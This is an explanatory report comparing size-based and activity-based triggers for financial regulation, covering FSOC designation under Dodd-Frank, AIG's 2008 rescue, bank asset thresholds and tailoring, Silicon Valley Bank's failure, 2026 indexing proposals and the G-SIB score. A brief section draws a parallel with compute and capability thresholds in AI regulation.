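# Size-based and activity-based designation of systemically important financial institutions, and the same choice in AI regulation

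## Designation, and the difference between size and activity as its trigger

A systemically important financial institution (SIFI) is a financial firm whose distress could harm the wider financial system and the economy. The term became common after the 2008 financial crisis, in which several firms that were not banks played a large part. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (the Council, or FSOC), a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate an individual nonbank, which places it under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A nonbank is a financial company, such as an insurer, asset manager or finance company, that is neither a bank nor a bank's holding company. The Council can instead press for rules on a risky product or practice that apply to every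 firm engaged in it. Regulators, firms and scholars have argued since the Act passed about which power the Council should prefer and how much a firm's size should count.

Both powers rest on the idea of systemic risk, which is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads until the financial system can no longer lend, insure and move payments as it normally does. The Act refers to a threat to "financial stability" and leaves the Council to decide how severe that threat must be. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) set the threshold at events that could substantially impair the system's ability to support economic activity. The Council has set a higher threshold at other times.

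### How AIG's trouble reached other firms

In September 2008, American International Group (AIG), an insurer with customers in more than 130 countries, was running out of cash. Federal Reserve officials at first turned down the idea of helping, but then opened an $85 billion credit line. Later programmes and Treasury money brought the authorised aid to $182.3 billion. *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), by the GAO, whose auditors work for Congress, traces the losses to two businesses.

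One was the sale of credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on bonds. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. A unit called AIG Financial Products had sold this protection on collateralized debt obligations, which are securities that pass on the income from a pool of bonds or loans. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if those securities lost value or if AIG's own condition worsened. Both happened, and a downgrade of AIG's credit rating brought new demands for cash when the company was least able to raise it.

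The other business was securities lending. AIG's life insurers lent out securities they owned, took cash as collateral, and put the cash into investments such as mortgage-backed securities. This works as long as the borrowers keep renewing the loans. When they return the securities instead, the insurer has to repay their cash, and in 2008 AIG's insurers could sell the mortgage securities to raise it only at a heavy loss.

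Regulators call the routes by which one firm's distress reaches others transmission channels. The Council's original guidance, from 2012, named three.

The exposure channel carries losses from a failing firm to the firms it owes money. At AIG, these were mainly the buyers of its swaps. The rescue addressed their exposure directly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to a special-purpose vehicle, which bought the debt obligations from AIG's counterparties, and the counterparties agreed in return to cancel the swaps.

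The asset liquidation channel can harm firms that have no contract with the failing firm. When a firm must sell assets to raise cash, the sales push prices down, and everyone else who holds the same assets loses money. AIG's insurance subsidiaries faced having to sell their mortgage securities in this way. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve authorised a further $37.8 billion to borrow securities from them, which gave them cash without a fire sale.

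Through the critical service channel, a firm's failure harms customers who cannot quickly replace what it provided. If an insurer failed, households and businesses would be left without cover. The evidence from AIG is weakest for this channel because the losses arose elsewhere in the group.

Supporters of regulating the activity and supporters of supervising the firm could both cite this case. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission laid much of the blame on the deregulation of derivatives. State insurance regulators could not regulate AIG's swaps, although the swaps resembled insurance contracts. On this view, the law failed to cover a product, and a rule for that product would have closed the gap at AIG and every other seller.

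The securities lending does not fit that view well, because it took place inside life insurers that state regulators did supervise. Peirce, in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, presents it as a neglected part of the story and a reason to doubt that more oversight of firms like AIG would prevent the next crisis. But the lending can also support a case for supervising the whole firm. The swaps and the lending drained the same pool of cash at the same time, and a regulator who watched only one of them would have missed the total. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, similarly argue that a firm's danger depends on how its activities and risk management combine, so rules for single activities cannot catch all of it.

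AIG already had a supervisor for the whole group, which complicates their argument. Because AIG owned a savings bank, it was supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose duties, according to GAO, included spotting systemic weaknesses. The inquiry commission considered that office a weak regulator and thought AIG had benefited from having it as its supervisor. Supervising the whole firm evidently does little good if the supervisor lacks the skill or the will to use its position.

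AIG's activities explain why it was failing, and its size determined how much damage its failure could do. An insurer a hundredth as large with the same mix of business could have run out of cash just as fast, but few people outside it would have noticed. A giant insurer without swaps or securities lending would not have faced these particular demands for cash.

### The powers in the Dodd-Frank Act

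The U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* section gives the Council ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal agencies (among them the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission), and an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints. Five nonvoting members, three of them state regulators, advise the Council. Most decisions take a simple majority, but designation takes two-thirds of the voting members then serving (seven votes when all ten seats are filled), including the Treasury Secretary's. The Secretary, who changes with the administration, can therefore block any designation.

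Section 113 of the Act gives the Council two alternative grounds, set out in the U.S. Code's *Council authority* pages:

- **Distress.** Material financial distress at the firm, roughly the condition of a company in imminent danger of insolvency or default, could threaten US financial stability.
- **Activities.** The "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix" of what the firm does could threaten it, even if the firm itself is in good health.

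Under the distress standard, the Council assumes that the firm is in deep trouble and works out what would happen to everyone else. There has been dispute over whether it should also estimate how likely that trouble is. Under either standard, the Council must weigh eleven considerations. They include the firm's leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money), its dealings with other large financial firms, its reliance on short-term funding, its importance as a source of credit, whether it owns its assets or manages them for others, and how far another regulator already oversees it. Size is one of several attributes listed within a single consideration, and the amount of the firm's financial assets is part of another. The last consideration is any other risk-related factor the Council thinks appropriate, so the list limits the Council only slightly.

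A firm that objects can ask the Council for a hearing. If it loses, it has 30 days to sue, and under the U.S. Code (2011) the court can consider only whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious". The Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

Section 165, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for designated nonbanks than for firms without similar risks. These must include risk-based capital requirements and leverage limits, unless the Federal Reserve finds them unsuitable for a particular firm. The standards must also cover liquidity (cash, or assets that a firm can quickly turn into cash), a plan for winding the firm up in an orderly way, and yearly stress tests. To limit risk through the exposure channel, a designated firm may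 not have credit exposure to any one outside company above 25 percent of its own capital stock and surplus.

Section 165 also covers large bank holding companies, for which no vote is necessary. The standards apply to those with at least $250 billion in total assets, a threshold Congress raised from $50 billion in 2018. The same section requires the Federal Reserve to avoid, as far as possible, sharp jumps in the standards when a firm's risk factors change only slightly, a requirement that is hard to reconcile with a fixed dollar threshold.

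Most of this never took effect for nonbanks. The Federal Reserve proposed stricter standards but never finished them for the designated nonbanks, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). One difficulty was that the Fed, a bank regulator, had to adapt bank rules to businesses that work quite differently.

Section 120 gives the Council its other power, to recommend stricter rules for an activity to the agencies that already regulate the firms engaged in it. The Council can do this if it concludes that the way firms carry on the activity could spread serious losses or shortages of cash through the system. It has to consult the agencies, invite public comment and take account of the cost to long-term economic growth. The recommendation can go as far as a ban on the activity. According to the text published by FindLaw, the agency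 must then adopt the recommended standards, adopt similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will do neither. If the firms have no such regulator, the Council can only report to Congress and suggest a law.

Designation is therefore much the stronger power, because it binds the firm, while a recommendation under section 120 does not bind the agency. The Council has used section 120 once, in 2012, for money market funds, four years after investors fled the Reserve Primary Fund. Before the crisis, the power might have achieved little against AIG's swaps. State insurance regulators were excluded, so a recommendation about the swaps would have gone to the Office of Thrift Supervision or to Congress. Kress and colleagues consider this kind of fragmented regulation the main reason an activities-only approach cannot work in the United States. The Council has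 changed its preference more than once, and its latest proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would again put activities first and keep designation for any remaining risks.

### Two questions inside "size versus activity"

The phrase "size versus activity" combines two separate questions. The first is what the rule regulates, which can be a firm and everything it does (entity-based regulation) or a product or practice wherever it occurs (the activities-based approach). The second is what triggers the rule, which can be a size threshold (a fixed amount, usually of total assets) or a finding about something closer to the risk. The two questions are easy to confuse in section 113, under which the Council may designate a firm for its "activities" but the whole firm is then supervised.

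| | Size sets the rule off | Something closer to the risk sets it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The rule covers a whole firm** | Bank holding companies with $250 billion or more in assets (section 165) | Nonbanks that the Council designates (section 113) |
| **The rule covers an activity** | Initial margin on uncleared swaps, which US rules require from a financial counterparty only if its swap positions exceed $8 billion | The Council's 2012 recommendations on money market funds (section 120) |

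All four nonbanks that the Council has ever designated (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife) belong in the section 113 cell, and the Council relied on the distress standard for each. All four were very large, and under the 2012 guidance the Council began with six simple numerical measures. But it used those measures to decide which firms to examine more closely, and two further stages of review came before a vote. The Council ended Prudential's designation in 2018, when the company had more assets than when it was designated. A rule based on size alone could not have allowed that. The Congressional Research Service found the published reasons for the release hard to credit, so it is poor evidence that the Council measured risk well.

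Congress could have set a dollar threshold for nonbanks, as it did for banks, but it settled on case-by-case designation as a compromise. A good reason to avoid a dollar threshold is that the same sum carries different risks in different industries. If an asset manager invests $100 billion for its clients, the clients bear the losses, whereas a finance company that has lent out $100 billion and funds itself with overnight borrowing can become insolvent within a week.

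When the Council judges each firm separately, every judgement is open to challenge. A bank holding company that reaches $250 billion in assets, by contrast, can dispute only the calculation. The Council took more than a year after completing its designation rule to designate any firm, and it has designated no new ones since 2014. With only four firms on the list, each could complain of being singled out. None of the four has been under designation since 2018.

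The choice between designating firms and regulating activities involves a different trade-off. Supervising designated firms can catch a combination of activities like AIG's, but it misses many smaller firms that all make the same bet and get into trouble together. Kress and colleagues, who defend designation, concede that activity rules handle that second problem better and also reduce the incentive to move business to wherever supervision is lightest. They favor using both approaches, and nothing in the Act prevents the Council from doing so.

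### The similar choice for AI

Lawmakers who want stricter rules for the most advanced AI models have also had to decide what triggers the rules and what the rules cover. The easiest trigger to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Like a bank's total assets, training compute is a proxy for the risk the rule is meant to address. A capability threshold is more directly tied to that risk. It is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, that triggers additional safeguards or duties when a model reaches it. Somebody has to test for the ability and judge the result, much as the Council has to judge a nonbank. The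 rules can cover a single model, or the developer and everything it does.

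## Banks: heightened rules above a fixed amount of assets

Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act is the closest US financial law comes to a rule based on size alone. It originally covered every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in total assets, without requiring a finding that the particular company was dangerous.

The threshold put very different companies in the same class. JPMorgan Chase had about $2 trillion in assets in 2010, roughly forty times as much as the smallest company covered. The Fed made some allowance for this by starting additional and stricter capital and liquidity requirements at $250 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog. But regional banks still had to run stress tests and write plans for their own failure, and they lobbied for a higher threshold. Greg Becker, the chief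 executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2015 that banks like it did not present systemic risks.

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of May 2018 released companies with less than $100 billion in assets from most of section 165 almost at once and kept the standards mandatory for those with $250 billion or more. For companies in between, the standards stopped applying automatically after eighteen months, but the Fed could reimpose any of them if it thought this appropriate for financial stability or the company's own soundness. The law also changed "may" to "shall" in the passage on adjusting the standards to a firm's risk, which made these adjustments mandatory for the Fed.

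### The 2019 tailoring categories

In October 2019, the Fed and the other federal bank regulators issued what they called the tailoring rule. It sorts companies with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* describes the categories as based on size and risk.

| Category | Which companies | Main requirements |
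| --- | --- | --- |
| I | The eight US global systemically important banks, which regulators identify with a score that includes size | The strictest standards, including an extra capital surcharge |
| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in cross-border activity | Yearly Fed stress tests and full liquidity requirements |
| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Yearly Fed stress tests; full or reduced liquidity requirements |
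| IV | All others with $100 billion or more | Fed stress tests every two years; a liquidity coverage requirement only if short-term wholesale funding reaches $50 billion |

Each indicator other than total assets measures something that can make a bank riskier than its size suggests. Cross-border activity makes a failure harder to manage. Nonbank assets are held in subsidiaries outside the bank itself. Short-term wholesale funding is money from large lenders who can withdraw it quickly, and the Fed gives more weight to the funding they are most likely to withdraw. Off-balance-sheet exposure includes promises such as undrawn credit lines.

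These indicators can move a company up a category but not down. A cautious lender with $260 billion in assets is in Category III even if its other indicators are low, and no category covers a lender with $95 billion, however risky it is. So the 2019 rule is still a size threshold, with some adjustment for risk above $100 billion.

### Arguments for and against a fixed line

The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* presents the case for asset thresholds, which is that they make treatment objective and transparent and leave little room for regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm rearranges its business to escape a rule. Banks already report their total assets every quarter, so regulators need almost no extra resources to apply the rule. A growing bank can foresee years ahead that it will cross the threshold and hire the staff it will need, and it has little to contest in court.

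The same paper warns of "cliff" effects, in which one more dollar of assets can bring a large block of new costs because the rules depend on a single number. Such a cliff is harder to defend because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) found, there is no natural place to put it. When banks are ranked by size, each is only slightly larger than the next, and banks of similar size differ in many other ways. Even the twelve-indicator score for the largest global banks gives no clear point at which a bank becomes systemically important.

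A fixed threshold also gets stricter every year. Banks' balance sheets grow with prices and the economy, so a bank that keeps the same share of the market eventually crosses it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, has complained that such thresholds are based only on a bank's assets, regardless of its activities, according to Banking Dive.

### How banks behave near a line

If crossing an asset threshold is expensive, banks will probably try to stay below it. Most of the evidence comes from a lower threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act, at $10 billion, because many more banks are near it. Crossing that threshold brought stress tests (until the 2018 law lifted them for smaller banks), supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a cap on the fees a bank can charge shops for debit-card payments. These burdens are lighter than those under section 165, but the incentive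 to avoid them is similar.

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study, which infers investors' expectations from share price movements around news. The results implied that investors expected higher net regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds. Banks just below a threshold then grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates. However, the slowdown depends partly on the comparison, since banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets slowed their loan growth relative to smaller banks but sped it up relative to larger ones.

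That detail comes from *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021), which argues that banks mostly delay crossing the $10 billion threshold until they can do it on good terms. The paper uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in growth at banks near $10 billion, from before the new rules to after, with the change at banks of other sizes over the same period. Banks approaching the threshold took in deposits more slowly, then crossed it by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

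Nicoletti explained the logic to Knowledge@Wharton, in an interview quoted by Treasury News Network. The new requirements bring fixed costs, which a bank can spread over more income-earning assets if it grows well past the threshold in one step. A bank that grew only slightly past it would bear the same costs with little extra income.

While banks held back, their investment portfolios grew more slowly and their return on assets fell. Ballew and colleagues found no drop in small-business lending and no change in loan rates. Bouwman and colleagues did find higher rates, but they looked only at syndicated loans, which several lenders make together to large borrowers. The newer estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant when Ballew and colleagues added controls for each bank's fixed characteristics.

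The most important finding for financial stability is that banks crossing the asset threshold bought larger and riskier targets than they otherwise would have. The rule was meant to make growing banks safer, but it gave them a reason to grow suddenly through risky acquisitions.

The higher thresholds are harder to study. Ballew and colleagues counted only 25 acquisitions by banks around $50 billion during their sample period, and four around $250 billion. The New York Fed's bloggers, who found signs of avoidance at $10 billion, had only anecdotes about banks staying just below the higher thresholds. Siedlarek and Wang's Cleveland Fed study, *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring*, explains that the 2019 rule added a smaller set of requirements at each of several thresholds instead of all of them at $50 billion. This change should have weakened the incentive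 to stay below any single threshold.

New York Community Bancorp ran into trouble after suddenly crossing the $100 billion threshold in March 2023, when it bought much of the failed Signature Bank. The following January it cut its dividend, partly to build up the capital it needed as a Category IV company, and reported heavy losses on property loans. Its shares collapsed, and it needed about $1 billion from outside investors. The bad loans were the deeper problem and would have hurt the bank even if it had stayed below $100 billion.

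### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that backed them. Those funds had plenty of money in 2020 and 2021, so SVB's deposits grew quickly, and the assets of its parent company rose from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. SVB put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage-backed securities that paid low fixed rates. When the Fed raised interest rates sharply in 2022, the market value of those securities fell. Deposits also shrank as start-ups spent their savings.

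On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed new capital. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, or above the $250,000 per customer that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees. Customers with uninsured deposits had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning, but California's regulator closed it. SVB had reported about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022.

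That total put SVB's parent in Category IV. Under the original law, it would have faced the stricter standards years earlier, because it passed $50 billion in 2017. Under the 2019 rule, it did not have to meet the liquidity coverage requirement, which obliges a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It could also leave unrealized losses on its securities out of its regulatory capital. Because the Fed phased in its requirements slowly for growing banks, SVB would not have taken its first Fed stress test until 2024, three years after passing $100 billion. None of the rule's extra indicators directly measured uninsured deposits or exposure to rising interest rates, the two causes of SVB's failure.

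By law, the FDIC normally has to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which would have left SVB's uninsured depositors facing losses. An exception for systemic risk requires approval from two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Fed's board and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. On March 12 they approved it for SVB and for Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets, and the government guaranteed every deposit at both banks.

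Officials had treated two banks as systemic although both were below the $250 billion line, one by more than half. This counts against that line, but it does not show that $100 billion would have been the right figure. Neither failed bank was enormous, and officials feared runs at many other banks with large uninsured deposits and losses on their bonds. Regulators apply a size threshold to each bank separately, so it is poorly suited to a weakness that dozens of mid-sized banks share.

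### Would the old rules have saved it?

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review that April, under Michael Barr, then Vice Chair for Supervision. The review listed SVB's directors and managers first among the causes, then faulted supervisors for not understanding how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and for not making it fix the problems they did find. The last of its four main findings was that the 2019 rule and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards, added complexity and made supervisors less assertive.

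Barr's review, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), concluded that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Fed staff estimated that under the earlier liquidity coverage rule, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. A breach like that would have forced a discussion of the bank's liquidity months before the run.

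Critics doubt that the old rules would have changed the outcome. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* objects that the Fed blamed the 2018 law when it should have blamed inflation and its own interest-rate increases. The details of the old rules partly support the critics. The Fed's main stress scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds, so an earlier test could easily have made the bank look healthy. The liquidity rule assumes that ordinary businesses withdraw at most 40 percent of their uninsured deposits over 30 days. SVB's customers withdrew or tried to withdraw more than 80 percent of all its deposits in two days, so a buffer built to that rule would have been too small once the run began.

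The better argument for the old rules is that in 2021 and 2022, a bank that had to count its unrealized losses in its capital, or to report a liquidity shortfall, might have sold bonds or raised money while its losses were small and its customers calm. That is plausible, but it depends on supervisors acting on what they saw, and SVB's supervisors had already seen many problems there. The Fed's Inspector General also concluded that supervisors had not adjusted their approach as the bank grew and had not scrutinized how rising rates would affect its investments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB* (2023).

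Part of the Fed's self-criticism, its conclusions about the diminished role of supervisors, is hard to test because nobody can measure how much bolder an examiner would have been under a different Vice Chair. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a bankregblog post, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the Fed's review and also the most nebulous.

Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling and presented its preliminary findings in September 2026. According to Once, Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and they were unsure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the tailoring mandate had not caused the delays.

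Starling's finding contradicts the 2023 review less than it seems to, because it concerns why supervisors were slow. Barr made the narrower claim that SVB would have held more capital and cash under the earlier rules, and the finding leaves that open. The Fed has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called it an attempt to rewrite history. *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) argues that decisions by the Fed's board made SVB's failure possible. Neither Vice Chair was a neutral judge, since Barr had helped write the Dodd-Frank Act as a Treasury official and Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule.

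If Starling is right about the examiners, the case for automatic rules is stronger, because a fixed threshold applies even when the people in charge are timid. For banks of SVB's size, the 2018 law had replaced an automatic standard with the Fed's discretion, which is least useful in an organization where staff feel safest doing nothing.

### Raising and indexing the thresholds in 2026

Since January 2026, the debate in Washington has mostly been about raising the thresholds. That month, Bowman proposed adjusting them for growth in nominal GDP, which rises with both inflation and real growth. Risk.net's analysis, *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, put the increase since the last update at 41.8 percent. The $100 billion threshold would rise to about $142 billion, the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion, and the $700 billion threshold to about $993 billion.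 Five banks would leave Category III, and two others, Synchrony and Flagstar (the renamed New York Community Bancorp), would fall below the large-bank threshold.

An inflation index would put the lowest threshold nearer $125 billion, because consumer prices rose by only about a quarter over roughly the same period. Inflation alone is the right adjustment if the aim is to keep the threshold constant in real terms. GDP makes more sense if the concern is how much a bank could damage the whole economy, because a bank of a given size matters less in a larger economy. Neither index would make total assets a better measure of risk, and a bank with Signature's $110 billion would be outside the framework under both.

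Regulators have already taken steps to index smaller thresholds. The FDIC adopted indexing for thresholds in its own rules, and the *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) urged the FDIC, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to adopt a joint framework for the large-bank categories. In March, the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) proposed indexing certain dollar thresholds in the capital rules to inflation.

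The March proposals would also tighten one requirement that SVB had escaped. According to the OCC (2026), the national-bank supervisor, certain large banks would have to count unrealized gains and losses on some securities in their capital after a transition period. Orrick (2026), a law firm, says the new requirement would apply to banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets. Total assets decide which banks the rule covers, but the rule addresses a specific risk, so it uses size in a more limited way than the original section 165 did. Barr, still a member of the Fed's board, cast the board's only vote against the package and called its overall reductions in capital "unnecessary and unwise".

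In June, bank trade associations asked the Fed to adjust its 2019 thresholds for growth and inflation, index them automatically from then on, and reconsider the number of categories (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, named American Express and Deutsche Bank's US arm among the biggest beneficiaries of an update. By early October, the Fed was planning to raise the size thresholds at which tougher standards apply, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

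Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed was still developing its proposal. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the proposal would update fixed-dollar cutoffs in rules that belong to the Fed alone and index them through a five-year mechanism. Bowman stressed the benefit to small banks and said some cutoffs had not changed in four decades.

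The Fed can raise the $100 billion threshold for its own standards, because the 2018 law left those to its discretion, but only Congress can change the statutory $250 billion threshold. House Republicans French Hill and Andy Barr proposed a package in January that would index asset thresholds to nominal GDP, and Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reported a Republican bill in the Senate in September. At the start of December 2026, the thresholds for large banks were still $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion.

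## The largest global banks: a score in which size is one part of five

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators that writes minimum standards for national authorities to adopt, took a middle course between a fixed asset threshold and case-by-case judgment. Each year it scores the world's largest banks on thirteen indicators. Size is one of them and counts for a fifth of the score. Most of the others measure particular kinds of business, such as derivatives, payments and lending abroad. Banks that score high enough become global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and must fund more of their business with shareholders' money. A G-SIB can keep doing any of the business that raised its score, as long as it has the extra capital.

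The score estimates how much harm a bank's failure would do and does not measure how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* compares this to "loss-given-default", lenders' term for how much they would lose if a borrower stopped paying. The Council's distress standard for nonbanks works in much the same way.

### From market share to capital surcharge

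Each indicator score is the bank's share of a total, in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total for an indicator scores 300 on that indicator. The indicators combine into five category scores, and the bank's overall score is the average of those five.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators and their weight in the overall score | Why the category counts |
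| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures, on and off the balance sheet (20%) | Other banks cannot quickly replace a very large one |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) | Losses spread through contracts |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody and payments (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) | Customers may struggle to find another provider |
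| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value because they have no market price, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | A complex bank takes longer to wind up, at greater cost |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country (10% each) | Authorities in several countries must coordinate |

The cut-off is 130 basis points. The Committee sorts banks above it into buckets 100 points wide, and each bucket carries a surcharge. The surcharge is extra common equity, set as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 1.5 percent surcharge needs an extra $15 billion of common equity.

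The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, named the first G-SIBs in 2011 and published its latest list on November 25, 2026. The membership below comes from *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the November 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
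| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | Sixteen others, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

Suppose that two banks each have 2 percent of the sample's total exposures, so both score 200 for size.

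| | Size | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity | Cross-border | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 100 | 300 |
| Bank B | 200 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 76 |

Bank A falls in bucket 2 and has a surcharge of 1.5 percent. Bank B, a plain domestic lender, stays off the list. An asset threshold would treat the two alike. A bank with zeros in the other four categories would need a size score of 650, or 6.5 percent of the exposures of all the banks in the sample, to reach an overall score of 130.

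The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 points because it found in 2013 that the category was affecting banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (looking after securities for their owners) more than it had intended. If Bank A scored 900 for substitutability instead of 400, the cap would reduce its overall score from 400 to 320 and keep its surcharge at 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent. The cap shows that regulators used judgment in designing the formula, even though applying it takes very little judgment. The Committee later said it would look for another way to measure the category so that it could remove the cap, but the cap is still in the rules.

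Supervisors may also override a score, though the Committee expects this to be rare. They have to base their case on the impact of the bank's failure and support it with evidence that others can check. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger case to raise it than to lower it. This rule guards against countries favoring their own banks.

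Because the score is built from shares, inflation does not push banks over the threshold, as it can with US asset thresholds. If every bank grows by 10 percent, no score changes. The drawback is that the score does not measure changes in the system as a whole. Leaving the cap aside, the scores of all the banks in the sample always add up to 10,000. If every large bank doubled its derivatives holdings in a year, their scores would stay the same, even though the world would probably be more dangerous.

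### How far the score escapes size

Size has more influence than its 20 percent weight suggests. It largely determines which banks are scored, because the sample consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, the previous year's G-SIBs, and any banks that national supervisors add. The other twelve indicators are also amounts of money rather than ratios, so a bank that doubles in size without changing its mix of business roughly doubles its score in every category. A small bank scores low in every category even if it funds itself recklessly.

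Irresberger, Bierth and Weiß (2017), in *Size is everything*, tested which characteristics of banks and insurers predicted that regulators would name them as globally systemic, and found that only size was significant. They also examined two measures of systemic risk that economists usually estimate from share prices. Marginal expected shortfall is a firm's average loss on the market's worst days. ΔCoVaR estimates how much worse the financial system's bad outcomes become when a particular firm is in distress. Using quantile regression, which can examine the most dangerous firms separately from typical ones, they found that the two measures gave inconclusive results about which firms had been systemically relevant during the crisis.

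Large banks tend to have large amounts of everything else in the formula, so a regression has trouble separating size from the things that grow with it. The first finding therefore doesn't show that regulators looked only at size, but it does mean that an outsider who knew only a firm's size could have guessed their decision fairly well. The second finding limits how far critics can use the first, since regulators who had relied on the two market measures would not have had a clear list either.

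The Office of Financial Research, a unit of the US Treasury that supports the Council, published *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* in 2017. According to Finadium, a research and consulting firm, the paper responded to US regulators' habit of using asset thresholds and argued that several factors together identify systemically important banks better than size does. The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest, because Irresberger and colleagues describe how regulators chose, while the Office of Financial Research argued about how they should choose.

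Because of the other categories, a smaller bank can be designated when a larger one is not. State Street had about $350 billion in assets at the end of 2024 and U.S. Bancorp had nearly twice as much, but only State Street is a G-SIB. State Street is a custody bank that held or administered more than $46 trillion of other people's securities, and few firms could take over that work quickly. Risk.net's *Threats posed by systemic banks vary by region* examined the 2019 list and found that size accounted for the designation of Chinese and Japanese banks. For banks in the European Union and Canada it was cross-border activity, for Swiss banks complexity, and for US banks the difficulty of replacing their services.

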